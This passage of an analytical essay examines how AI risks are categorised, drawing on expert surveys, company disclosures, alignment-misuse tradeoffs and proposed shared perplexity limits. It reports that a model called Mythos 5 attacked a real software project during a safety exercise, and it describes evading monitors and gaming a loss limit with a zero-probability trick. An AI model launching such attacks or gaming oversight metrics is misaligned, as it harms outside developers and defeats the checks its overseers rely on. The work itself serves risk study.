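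On this view, governments and researchers should monitor the rest. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to "shift incentives" and developers to act jointly to slow frontier development. Shah and colleagues add that better alignment techniques would help regulators by allowing models to be trained to meet loosely worded rules. This arrangement already works for some harms. For example, government statisticians publish labour's share of income without needing anything from Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

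For other harms, the companies have the best data. OpenAI can see whether people ask ChatGPT to make more of their decisions each year, and whether they question its advice less often. An outside researcher must rely on surveys or on volunteers who share their chats. SB 53 does not require developers to report such trends, so outsiders can track them closely only if companies choose to share the data or another law requires it.

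Developers also have more influence over institutions than this defence suggests. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A company that leaves structural risks to governments can still help decide what information governments get. It could start by publishing yearly figures on how much users rely on its models, without having to say what level of reliance would be dangerous.

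## A catalogue of AI risks and a survey of 272 experts

The list of 24 kinds of AI risk that researchers used to check OpenAI's framework comes from a public database, the MIT AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they compiled it from 1,725 descriptions of risks in 74 earlier documents. Members of the same team then asked 272 experts how severe each kind of risk could be, and later checked which ones the world's largest companies mention in public. All three studies cover misuse, system failure and competition together, and their results depend a good deal on how the researchers counted.

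### Where a risk without a culprit goes

The repository sorts risks by the kind of harm and, separately, by cause. To sort by cause, coders recorded who or what causes the harm (the entity), whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after end users begin using the system (deployment). They could do this for 1,480 of the descriptions.

| Question | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
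| Entity | AI system 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | after deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

Misuse and accident fit this scheme well. A human causing harm intentionally after deployment is the most common combination, at 18%, and an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment is second, at 14%.

Structural risk has no code of its own. The code "human" covers both a single scammer and a thousand companies reacting to one another. If a document says that market incentives erode privacy, without naming a culprit or a purpose, the coder would probably have to choose "other" for both entity and intent. About 12% of the coded risks are "other" on both, and 8% are "other" on all three questions.

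That 12% is not the share of AI risk that is structural, because "other" also covers harms that arise between people and AI systems, and descriptions too vague to classify, such as a warning that the tools for building language models are complex and could bring threats. Some structural risks are also coded under different categories, because coders followed each document's wording. For example, "developers cut corners to beat their rivals" sounds like a human cause, while "market pressure leads to unsafe systems" might be coded as "other", although both describe the same risk.

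The definition of intent is another problem. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that sells a product it expects to hurt some users would meet this definition even if it regrets the harm, so it would get the same code as scammers and terrorists. Krueger, who objected to calling a known side effect an accident, might approve of this, but most people would not call the company's conduct misuse.

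The shares also measure how often authors describe a risk, which may have little to do with how often it happens or how bad it is. Usually only one person coded each description, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. The repository doesn't record how one risk leads to another, so it can't show that competition caused an accident.

### How the experts rated the risks

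In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited experts by emailing people in their own database, asking participants to suggest colleagues, using professional networks, and posting a public self-nomination form. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Of the 272 who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

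Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for a future in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

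| Risk | Nearest category | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, misalignment or system failure | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment | System failure | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 17% | 7% |

Experts rated competition, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks equally severe on average without new safeguards, at 3.49 out of 5. They gave competition a lower chance of catastrophe than the other two, but its estimate of 17% has a 95% interval of 12% to 22%, which overlaps the interval of 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks. The survey therefore doesn't show which of these two is more dangerous. With pragmatic mitigations, experts put the chance of catastrophe from ordinary unreliability, which the repository calls a lack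 of capability or robustness, between 5% and 10%.

Safeguards reduced the rating for competition by more than half, and the other three by slightly less than half. This is surprising if structural risks are the hardest to reduce. One expert thought that AI developers could easily reduce competition among themselves, for instance by jointly owning an insurance company that polices its members, but was less certain about competition between countries. The scenario may also have made the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that organisations and governments all make an effort, whereas competitors usually wait for each other to act first. The 7% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a single careful developer could achieve.

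The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events. The scale puts a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion in losses, which in effect values a death at $100,000. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Unlike California's SB 53, the scale doesn't require a single incident, so slow harms can qualify. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching these thresholds than a gradual social change.

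Self-selection probably raised the ratings. People who are worried about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about its dangers, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Research on forecasting has also found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The ranking could still be right if all the ratings were too high by a similar amount, but the bias may vary because each risk had a different group of raters, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

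Sixty-eight experts rated competition. Only nine people on the full panel said they worked for a leading AI company, although the best evidence of competitive pressure is inside those companies. The survey ended before the AISI and Hugging Face incidents of 2026, which might have changed the ratings for misalignment.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

The ratings overlap because some of the risks cause others. The repository defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. If such a system causes a disaster, an expert could count it under competition, system failure, or both.

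The experts' written comments show that they used different rules to rate the risks. One expert, after reading the others' reasons, revised their scores for competition because "quite severe harm scenarios can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". The expert's examples were catastrophes that result from cutting corners on safety and from pressure to deploy. The expert didn't say whether the scores went up or down, but this reasoning would normally raise them. Another expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, partly because it leads to racing, which leads to dangerous systems. On that view, one disaster could raise the ratings for governance failure, competition and dangerous systems.

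Other experts counted only the final harm. One gave lack of transparency a low rating because the risks that follow from it already cover its effects. Another described interactions between AI agents more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in their own right.

The same kind of death could count under more than one risk. An expert who rated the risk from competition cited Adam Raine's suicide as a reason to rule out an outcome without deaths, and called competition a major factor in how chatbots behave. An expert who rated the loss of human agency also cited suicides linked to chatbots, but blamed people's dependence on AI for emotional support.

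Suppose that 20 of 100 equally likely futures contain one catastrophe each. In six of them, a system fails because its developer rushed, and in four a system fails for other reasons. In five, someone misuses a model that its developer released in a rush, and in the other five someone misuses a model that nobody rushed. Three experts who agree on all of this could still give different ratings if they used different counting rules.

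| What the expert counts | System failure | Misuse | Competition | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cause that contributed | 10% | 10% | 11% | 31% |
| Only the last step before the harm | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Only the earliest cause | 4% | 5% | 11% | 20% |

The expert who traced severe harms back to competition may have moved from the second row to one of the others. If so, the revision reflects a change in how the expert counts, not in how much danger they expect. Someone who counts only the earliest cause should also have lowered their rating for system failure, so it would help to know whether this expert did.

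Counting every cause is reasonable for someone choosing an intervention, since it shows how many catastrophes each one could prevent. In the example, removing the rush would prevent at most 11 catastrophes, and making systems perfectly reliable would prevent 10. But doing both would prevent 15, not 21, because six of the catastrophes are in both groups.

Overlap also makes it impossible to add up the survey's results. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new safeguards are introduced. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 ratings described the same catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the ratings as a high overall probability, because they did not ask the experts to estimate one and the catastrophes are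 probably correlated.

The survey researchers also write that the repository's 24 kinds of risk were meant to be mutually exclusive, but in the repository Slattery and colleagues say that many risks belong to several. The repository's coders put each description under the most relevant heading, but the survey gave its experts no similar rule for a catastrophe involving several kinds of risk. A later survey could first ask for the total chance of catastrophe, then for the share of catastrophes that would not have happened without a race.

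### What the largest companies mention

In a third study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They used a language model to help record whether each company acknowledged any of the 24 risks, and people checked the model's results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none.

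| Risk | Share of the top 100 that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |

Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, slightly more than the 68 that acknowledged any risk. They rarely said which risk a measure was for, so the study can't show which risks companies are addressing.

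The zero for competition is weak evidence that companies feel no pressure, because they would probably stay silent even if the pressure were strong. The category covers AI developers and countries that race at the expense of safety, which a supermarket has little reason to discuss in its annual report. An AI developer has more reason to discuss it, but its opponents in court could quote any admission.

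Companies do write about competition as a business risk. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of American companies' annual filings, which found that the AI risks they discussed were mainly legal and competitive. A company might warn investors, for example, that rivals could use AI better than it does. Such a warning is some evidence of pressure to move fast, but not an admission that speed makes the company's products less safe.

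The results for companies that build general-purpose AI are more informative, because these companies have the most influence over how the systems behave. Of the 13 such companies in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because they were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it up in December 2025. Both have published a good deal about misalignment, so including them would have narrowed the gap. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, and companies may have disclosed more since.

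Across the 24 risks, leaving out the welfare of AI systems, companies acknowledged the risks that experts rated most severe no more often than the others. The correlation was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The survey's double counting also affects this comparison. If experts rated competition as severe because it leads to unreliable systems, a company that warns about unreliable systems has acknowledged part of the same danger, but the study would still record it as not acknowledging competition.

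## Does the category decide the evidence and the intervention?

In the survey of 272 experts, one participant revised a severity rating after tracing disasters back to competition, perhaps without expecting any more harm than before. A choice of category can therefore change a number even when nobody has learned anything new about the danger. A bolder claim is that the category decides which facts are evidence and which interventions seem relevant. The argument for it has four premises:

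1. A category picks out one kind of cause.
2. The choice of cause fixes which alternatives people compare.
3. Those alternatives fix which observations matter.
4. People collect those observations and act on them.

All four claims are plausible. The first three concern definitions and logic, but the last concerns how people behave, so it needs support from research on investigators.

### From a category to a cause

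The categories are based on causes, but most of the harms discussed so far would need more than one kind of cause. A biological attack with a chatbot's help would need an attacker and a model that answers, and it would be more likely if companies keep releasing such models. Putting the attack in one category singles out one of these causes only if the categories are treated as exclusive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't treat them that way, and wanted to apply a structural perspective to every risk.

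In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the measures that reduce them, so the intervention decides the category. They put a danger in the misuse area, for example, because restricting access should help. This is a convenient way to organise a company's work, but it is not evidence that the category led anyone to the intervention.

### Why Willie Sutton robbed banks

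The step from a cause to a comparison relies on what philosophers call contrastive explanation. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else, and the right answer depends on that alternative. Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is, a line the real Sutton later denied saying. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than grocery shops. His answer assumes that he will rob something, which is what the priest wanted him to explain.

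Another of Garfinkel's examples is closer to structural risk. A teacher decides in advance to give exactly one A, and Mary gets it for an original essay. Her essay explains why she got the A rather than another student, but not why anyone got an A, because somebody else would have got it if hers had been dull. Similarly, if competition makes it nearly certain that some developer will release a dangerous system too early, one developer's carelessness explains which company did it but not why it happened at all. The one-agent test checks whether a case is like this.

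The cause we identify for Mythos 5's attack on a real software project depends on the comparison we are making. The open internet connection cannot explain why Mythos 5 attacked when most of the other models did not, because every model in the exercise had one. But it explains well why the attack reached a real developer rather than a simulated one. Budgets, schedules or habit might explain why AISI ran such a test with an open connection rather than a sealed one. These explanations are compatible because they answer different questions.

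However, choosing a category makes some comparisons seem natural without determining which one to use. Hong and colleagues and Reflection both studied misuse, and even the same threat, but Hong's team compared chatbots with the internet alone, while Reflection compared its new model with an older one. People who start from different categories can also want the same comparison, such as how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

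### From a comparison to the evidence

The next step is better supported, since a likelihood ratio always compares alternatives. Suppose a company cut its safety tests from three months to one week shortly before its system hurt someone. Using invented numbers, the probability of such a cut is 0.8 if competition pushed the company to hurry, 0.8 if its managers were careless for their own reasons, and 0.1 if the company took ordinary care and was unlucky.

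An investigator who compares competition with bad luck gets a likelihood ratio of 8 from the shortened tests. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of competition rises from 50% to about 89%. An investigator who compares competition with careless managers gets a ratio of 1 from the same evidence, which leaves the relative probability of those two explanations unchanged.

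An investigator can consider all three explanations at once. If each starts with a probability of one third, the evidence raises competition and careless managers to about 47% each and lowers bad luck to 6%. The obvious next step is to look for evidence that separates the two leading explanations, such as whether rival companies shortened their tests in the same months. The explanations being considered do determine which observations matter, but people can add more, whatever label someone first gave the case.

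In practice, people often leave useful comparisons out.

| Subject | What researchers or companies compared | A comparison they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift | Novices with and without chatbots | Attackers' access to models with and without one developer's restraint |
| The Mythos 5 attack | Several models in one exercise; one model under different instructions | Testers with more and less time |
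| OpenAI's 2025 safety framework | A model's abilities and a danger threshold | Regulators' ability to keep up before and after many companies release models |

The label may explain these gaps, but so may the difficulty of collecting data. A laboratory can rerun its own model the next morning, whereas comparing testers under different time pressure would require records from several organisations. People who study models may describe the danger as misalignment because models are what they can study, in which case the available data led them to the category. AI companies could help separate the two explanations because they have easy access to both their models and their release schedules. If they publish detailed studies of the models and nothing about the schedules, the difficulty of collecting data would not explain the gap well, but fear of lawsuits would.

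### What accident investigators look for

Safety researchers have studied whether people find what they expect to find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals. They assumed that every manual contains an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. They looked at each manual's assumptions about how causes combine, the factors it covered, and the steps in its investigation process.

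All eight manuals used what safety researchers call a complex linear model, in which a sequence of events leads to the accident and background conditions such as poor training weaken the defences against it. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that those causes typically become specific problems to fix.

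This supports the last premise less than the title of their study suggests, because they examined manuals and did not watch investigators use them. All eight manuals had the same type of model, so the study also cannot show that a different model would have led to different findings. A better test would give two groups of investigators the same accident file but different manuals, then compare the causes each group listed.

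The manuals were also broader than the categories of AI risk. Someone who followed one would examine the operator, the machine and the company, and so be unlikely to stop at a single kind of cause. A linear model is more likely to miss feedback loops, such as the one Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

The three researchers did interview investigators for a 2010 follow-up, which the charity Patient Safety Learning summarises. They asked 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden what gets in the way of the ideal of first finding the causes and then fixing them. The investigators described a wide range of obstacles, most of which were more like the organisational problems that contribute to accidents than like errors of reasoning. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those with a remedy that was practical at the time.

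If investigators stop once they reach something they can fix, the available interventions help determine which causes they find. Company safety plans show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its plan partly because they have no single technical solution, and OpenAI gave priority to risks it could measure. Interviews with 22 people can show that some accident investigations stop this way, but not how often. Investigators may also find it easier to describe the limits of their organisations than the flaws in their own thinking.

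Accidents may not correct a bad model. In a paper on biases in safety management, Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that major accidents have contradicted accepted ideas about safety, but only until people reinterpreted the accidents in hindsight to fit those ideas. Anyone who can fit every accident into their model is no longer testing it. A simple precaution is to write down beforehand which kinds of accident the model makes unlikely.

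Two of the AI cases show that a first label need not confine an investigation. Anthropic kept investigating its models' attacks after it had fixed the configuration error, and it withdrew its first interpretation. The NTSB started with a road accident and addressed most of its recommendations to public authorities. Both organisations are under close public scrutiny, so they may not be typical.

### Changing the evidence or changing the search

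The claim that the category decides the evidence has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the label changes what counts as evidence, so a fact that supports a claim about misuse can become irrelevant once people call the same danger structural. On the weak reading, the label changes what evidence people look for.

A simple objection to the strong thesis is that what counts as evidence depends on the hypothesis, whichever category it is filed under. For example, two researchers might study the claim that the models people can download in two years will triple a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. One files it under misuse because an attacker would use the model, and the other files it under structural risk because competition would put the model within reach. If a large trial with such a model finds no uplift, both should become less confident in the claim. If they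 started at the same probability and agree on how likely that result was, they should lower their confidence by the same amount, even though they categorize the claim differently.

As a defender of the strong thesis could point out, these two researchers would make different claims in real life. One would say that chatbots help novices, and the other that competition stops any single company from withholding that help. The trial bears directly on the first claim and hardly at all on the second. But this is a difference between two hypotheses, and either researcher could write down both and work out what each predicts without giving up their preferred category.

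The strong thesis therefore fails as a general claim. It holds in a limited way where a rule makes an outcome depend on the label, as in the Raine case, where strict liability depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. It can also seem to hold when the label is part of the hypothesis. Someone who asks whether a danger is mostly structural needs to know what rivals would do if one company stopped, but that need comes from the meaning of the question.

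The weak thesis still holds, and it matters because it is easy to mistake a failure to look for something as evidence that it wasn't there. Suppose an inquiry that looks for commercial pressure finds it 80% of the time when it exists, and never when it doesn't. If the inquiry doesn't report any, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, and a reader who thought pressure was 50% likely should lower that to about 17%. But if there was only a 10% chance that the inquiry looked, the probability that it wouldn't report pressure that existed is 0.92 (1 − 0.1 × 0.8), and the reader should lower their estimate only to about 48%.

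Readers need to know which category the investigators had in mind, because it affects how likely they were to notice something. An investigator who doesn't say what was out of scope can mislead careful readers without writing anything false. Järviniemi and colleagues said they had confined their investigation of Mythos 5 to alignment, so their silence about AISI's schedules is not evidence that the schedules were reasonable.

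### When better alignment helps an attacker

Selective searching does more harm if an intervention against one danger increases another, because the people who chose the intervention may not be measuring the second danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) may have this effect. They define AGI as hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities.

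A misaligned AGI might seek power over people. Alignment is supposed to prevent that by making the system pursue the aims of some person or group. But anyone in that group could then use the system against everyone outside it. An obedient AGI would be far more useful to a would-be dictator than one that pursued its own plans.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this follows from the meaning of alignment. A system that pursued the aims of everyone whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a tyrant's long plan. They distinguish static alignment, where the system's aims match people's present aims, from dynamic alignment, where its aims continue to match as people change their minds. Dynamic alignment makes more elaborate misuse possible because the system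 will follow each new instruction. A static system may become dangerous by drifting out of alignment.

Whether the tradeoff exists in practice therefore depends on developers' methods. Developers commonly use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to someone planning an attack, while harmlessness training makes it less useful. However, a small amount of further training can remove the harmlessness. One such method, constitutional AI, replaces human ratings with a model's own, and its developers acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

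The same alignment method can also carry very different misuse risks depending on how a company releases the model. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with a cleverly worded request. Retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal workings directly requires its weights. A company that publishes the weights gives everyone all three options.

The size of the tradeoff matters more than its existence. In the following invented example, better alignment halves the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment but multiplies the chance of one from misuse by 1.5. The two catastrophes are independent.

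| Situation | Misalignment | Misuse | At least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few dangerous users, before | 4% | 2% | 5.9% |
| Few dangerous users, after | 2% | 3% | 4.9% |
| More dangerous users, before | 4% | 5% | 8.8% |
| More dangerous users, after | 2% | 7.5% | 9.4% |

The same improvement reduces total danger in one situation and increases it in the other, but a team that measured only misalignment would report success in both.

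The AISI results suggest that the tradeoff depends on which good behaviour developers train for. Obedience and concern for outsiders both count as alignment, but only obedience clearly makes misuse easier. An explicit order not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays. A perfectly obedient model would have stopped every time, but it would also obey a criminal who ordered an attack. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly held back in AISI's simulations because it judged an attack on outsiders to be out of scope or harmful. That reluctance should also help somewhat against criminals, unless they convince the model that the target has agreed to the attack or train the reluctance away.

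### Defences outside the model

Other interventions work against several kinds of danger because they do not depend on what the model is like. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for these in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that training a model to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence against misuse, because the model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee might ask for help finding public profiles and then for help writing a persuasive email, but a marketing department could make the same requests.

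Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, they favour checks when an attacker tries to obtain materials. They expect the same defences to protect against misaligned AI.

The maintainer's refusal of Mythos 5's malicious code is a small test of that expectation. The decision did not depend on whether a criminal had ordered the attack or a model had come up with it during a test. The refusal shows that such a defence can work, but one case is not enough to show that it is reliable. A more tired or trusting maintainer might have accepted the change.

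Their reasons for worrying less about misalignment have held up less well. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they expect badly behaved systems to fail at less important tasks before anyone trusts them with more important ones. But Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before releasing it, as they expect organisations to do, and still missed the problem. This shows that passing the earlier tests is weaker evidence of safety than they assume, though it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

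They use "speculative" to mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare such a risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Calling a risk speculative doesn't imply that it is small. If anything, it is a reason to do the research, since observations are most valuable when they could settle a question.

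Their wider policy is resilience, which means preparing society to cope with unexpected developments. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful models, partly because it concentrates power in a few companies. They acknowledge that the two policies conflict. Making powerful AI widely available may prevent this concentration and help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems, but it would be dangerous if a model turned out to be uncontrollable. It also lets attackers download a capable model sooner. They think compromise between the two policies is unlikely to work, although they support greater transparency under either.

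Resilience measures therefore help with some categories of risk more than others. Filters and screening help against both misuse and misalignment, but do little about a gradual loss of control, in which nobody sends anything that a filter could block. Wide access to AI addresses one structural risk, concentrated power, but allows some additional misuse. Both approaches are called "resilience", but a government could adopt filters and screening without supporting the release of more open models.

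### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed an intervention that does not require anyone to list the dangers in advance. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and better models have lower values of both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

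Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from improvements in this kind of prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. Developers would therefore agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

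The limit would apply to a model whether the eventual danger came from a criminal, the model's own aims or too many companies using it at once. This is an advantage over safety frameworks that start from a fixed list of risks, but people cannot tell from a loss of 0.69 what to protect.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". That would be a loss of control without misuse or misalignment.

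Altman and Brockman's argument for joint limits is structural. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they think shared rules are needed so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and that they say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The harm to OpenAI's competitive position is some evidence that restraint is hard for one company alone. Knowing whether rivals sped up during the pause would help more, because it would show whether one company's restraint reduced the overall danger. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

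Even comparing two companies' models by loss per token takes some care. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 195, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference.

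Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is therefore infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company could use subtler ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods and save them up. If someone stole those methods, or the limit ended, progress could be very fast. They still support the proposal because it would gain time, but they would prefer a version that also restricts work on better methods.

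Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but pointed out that they leave out the later stage of reinforcement learning, a problem Pachocki had also named. In Kaplan's figures, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

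Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a higher risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to address competition could make the systems less safe, much as alignment can make misuse easier. This is a good reason to limit more than one measurement, which Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" allows. Kaplan would also track models' capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

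A joint limit could address several categories of risk at once. It would delay new help for attackers and give developers time to study misaligned behaviour, and no signatory would have to fall behind another. But these benefits depend on who joins. If the leading companies stopped at a limit and the developers of open-weight models continued at their recent pace, the public could download a model at that limit about three months later. It would take longer if those developers rely on copying the leaders, who would have stopped producing better models to copy. Altman and Brockman themselves say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so an agreement among a few large companies could also create a structural danger.

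Checking such an agreement would produce evidence that outsiders now lack. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines Dario Amodei's proposals for AI law, which include evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They could examine a model's training for signs of cheating on the limit. They might also read records of attempted misuse and learn whether managers had overruled staff who wanted more time for tests. A law that let them report only on a model's capabilities would waste much of that access.
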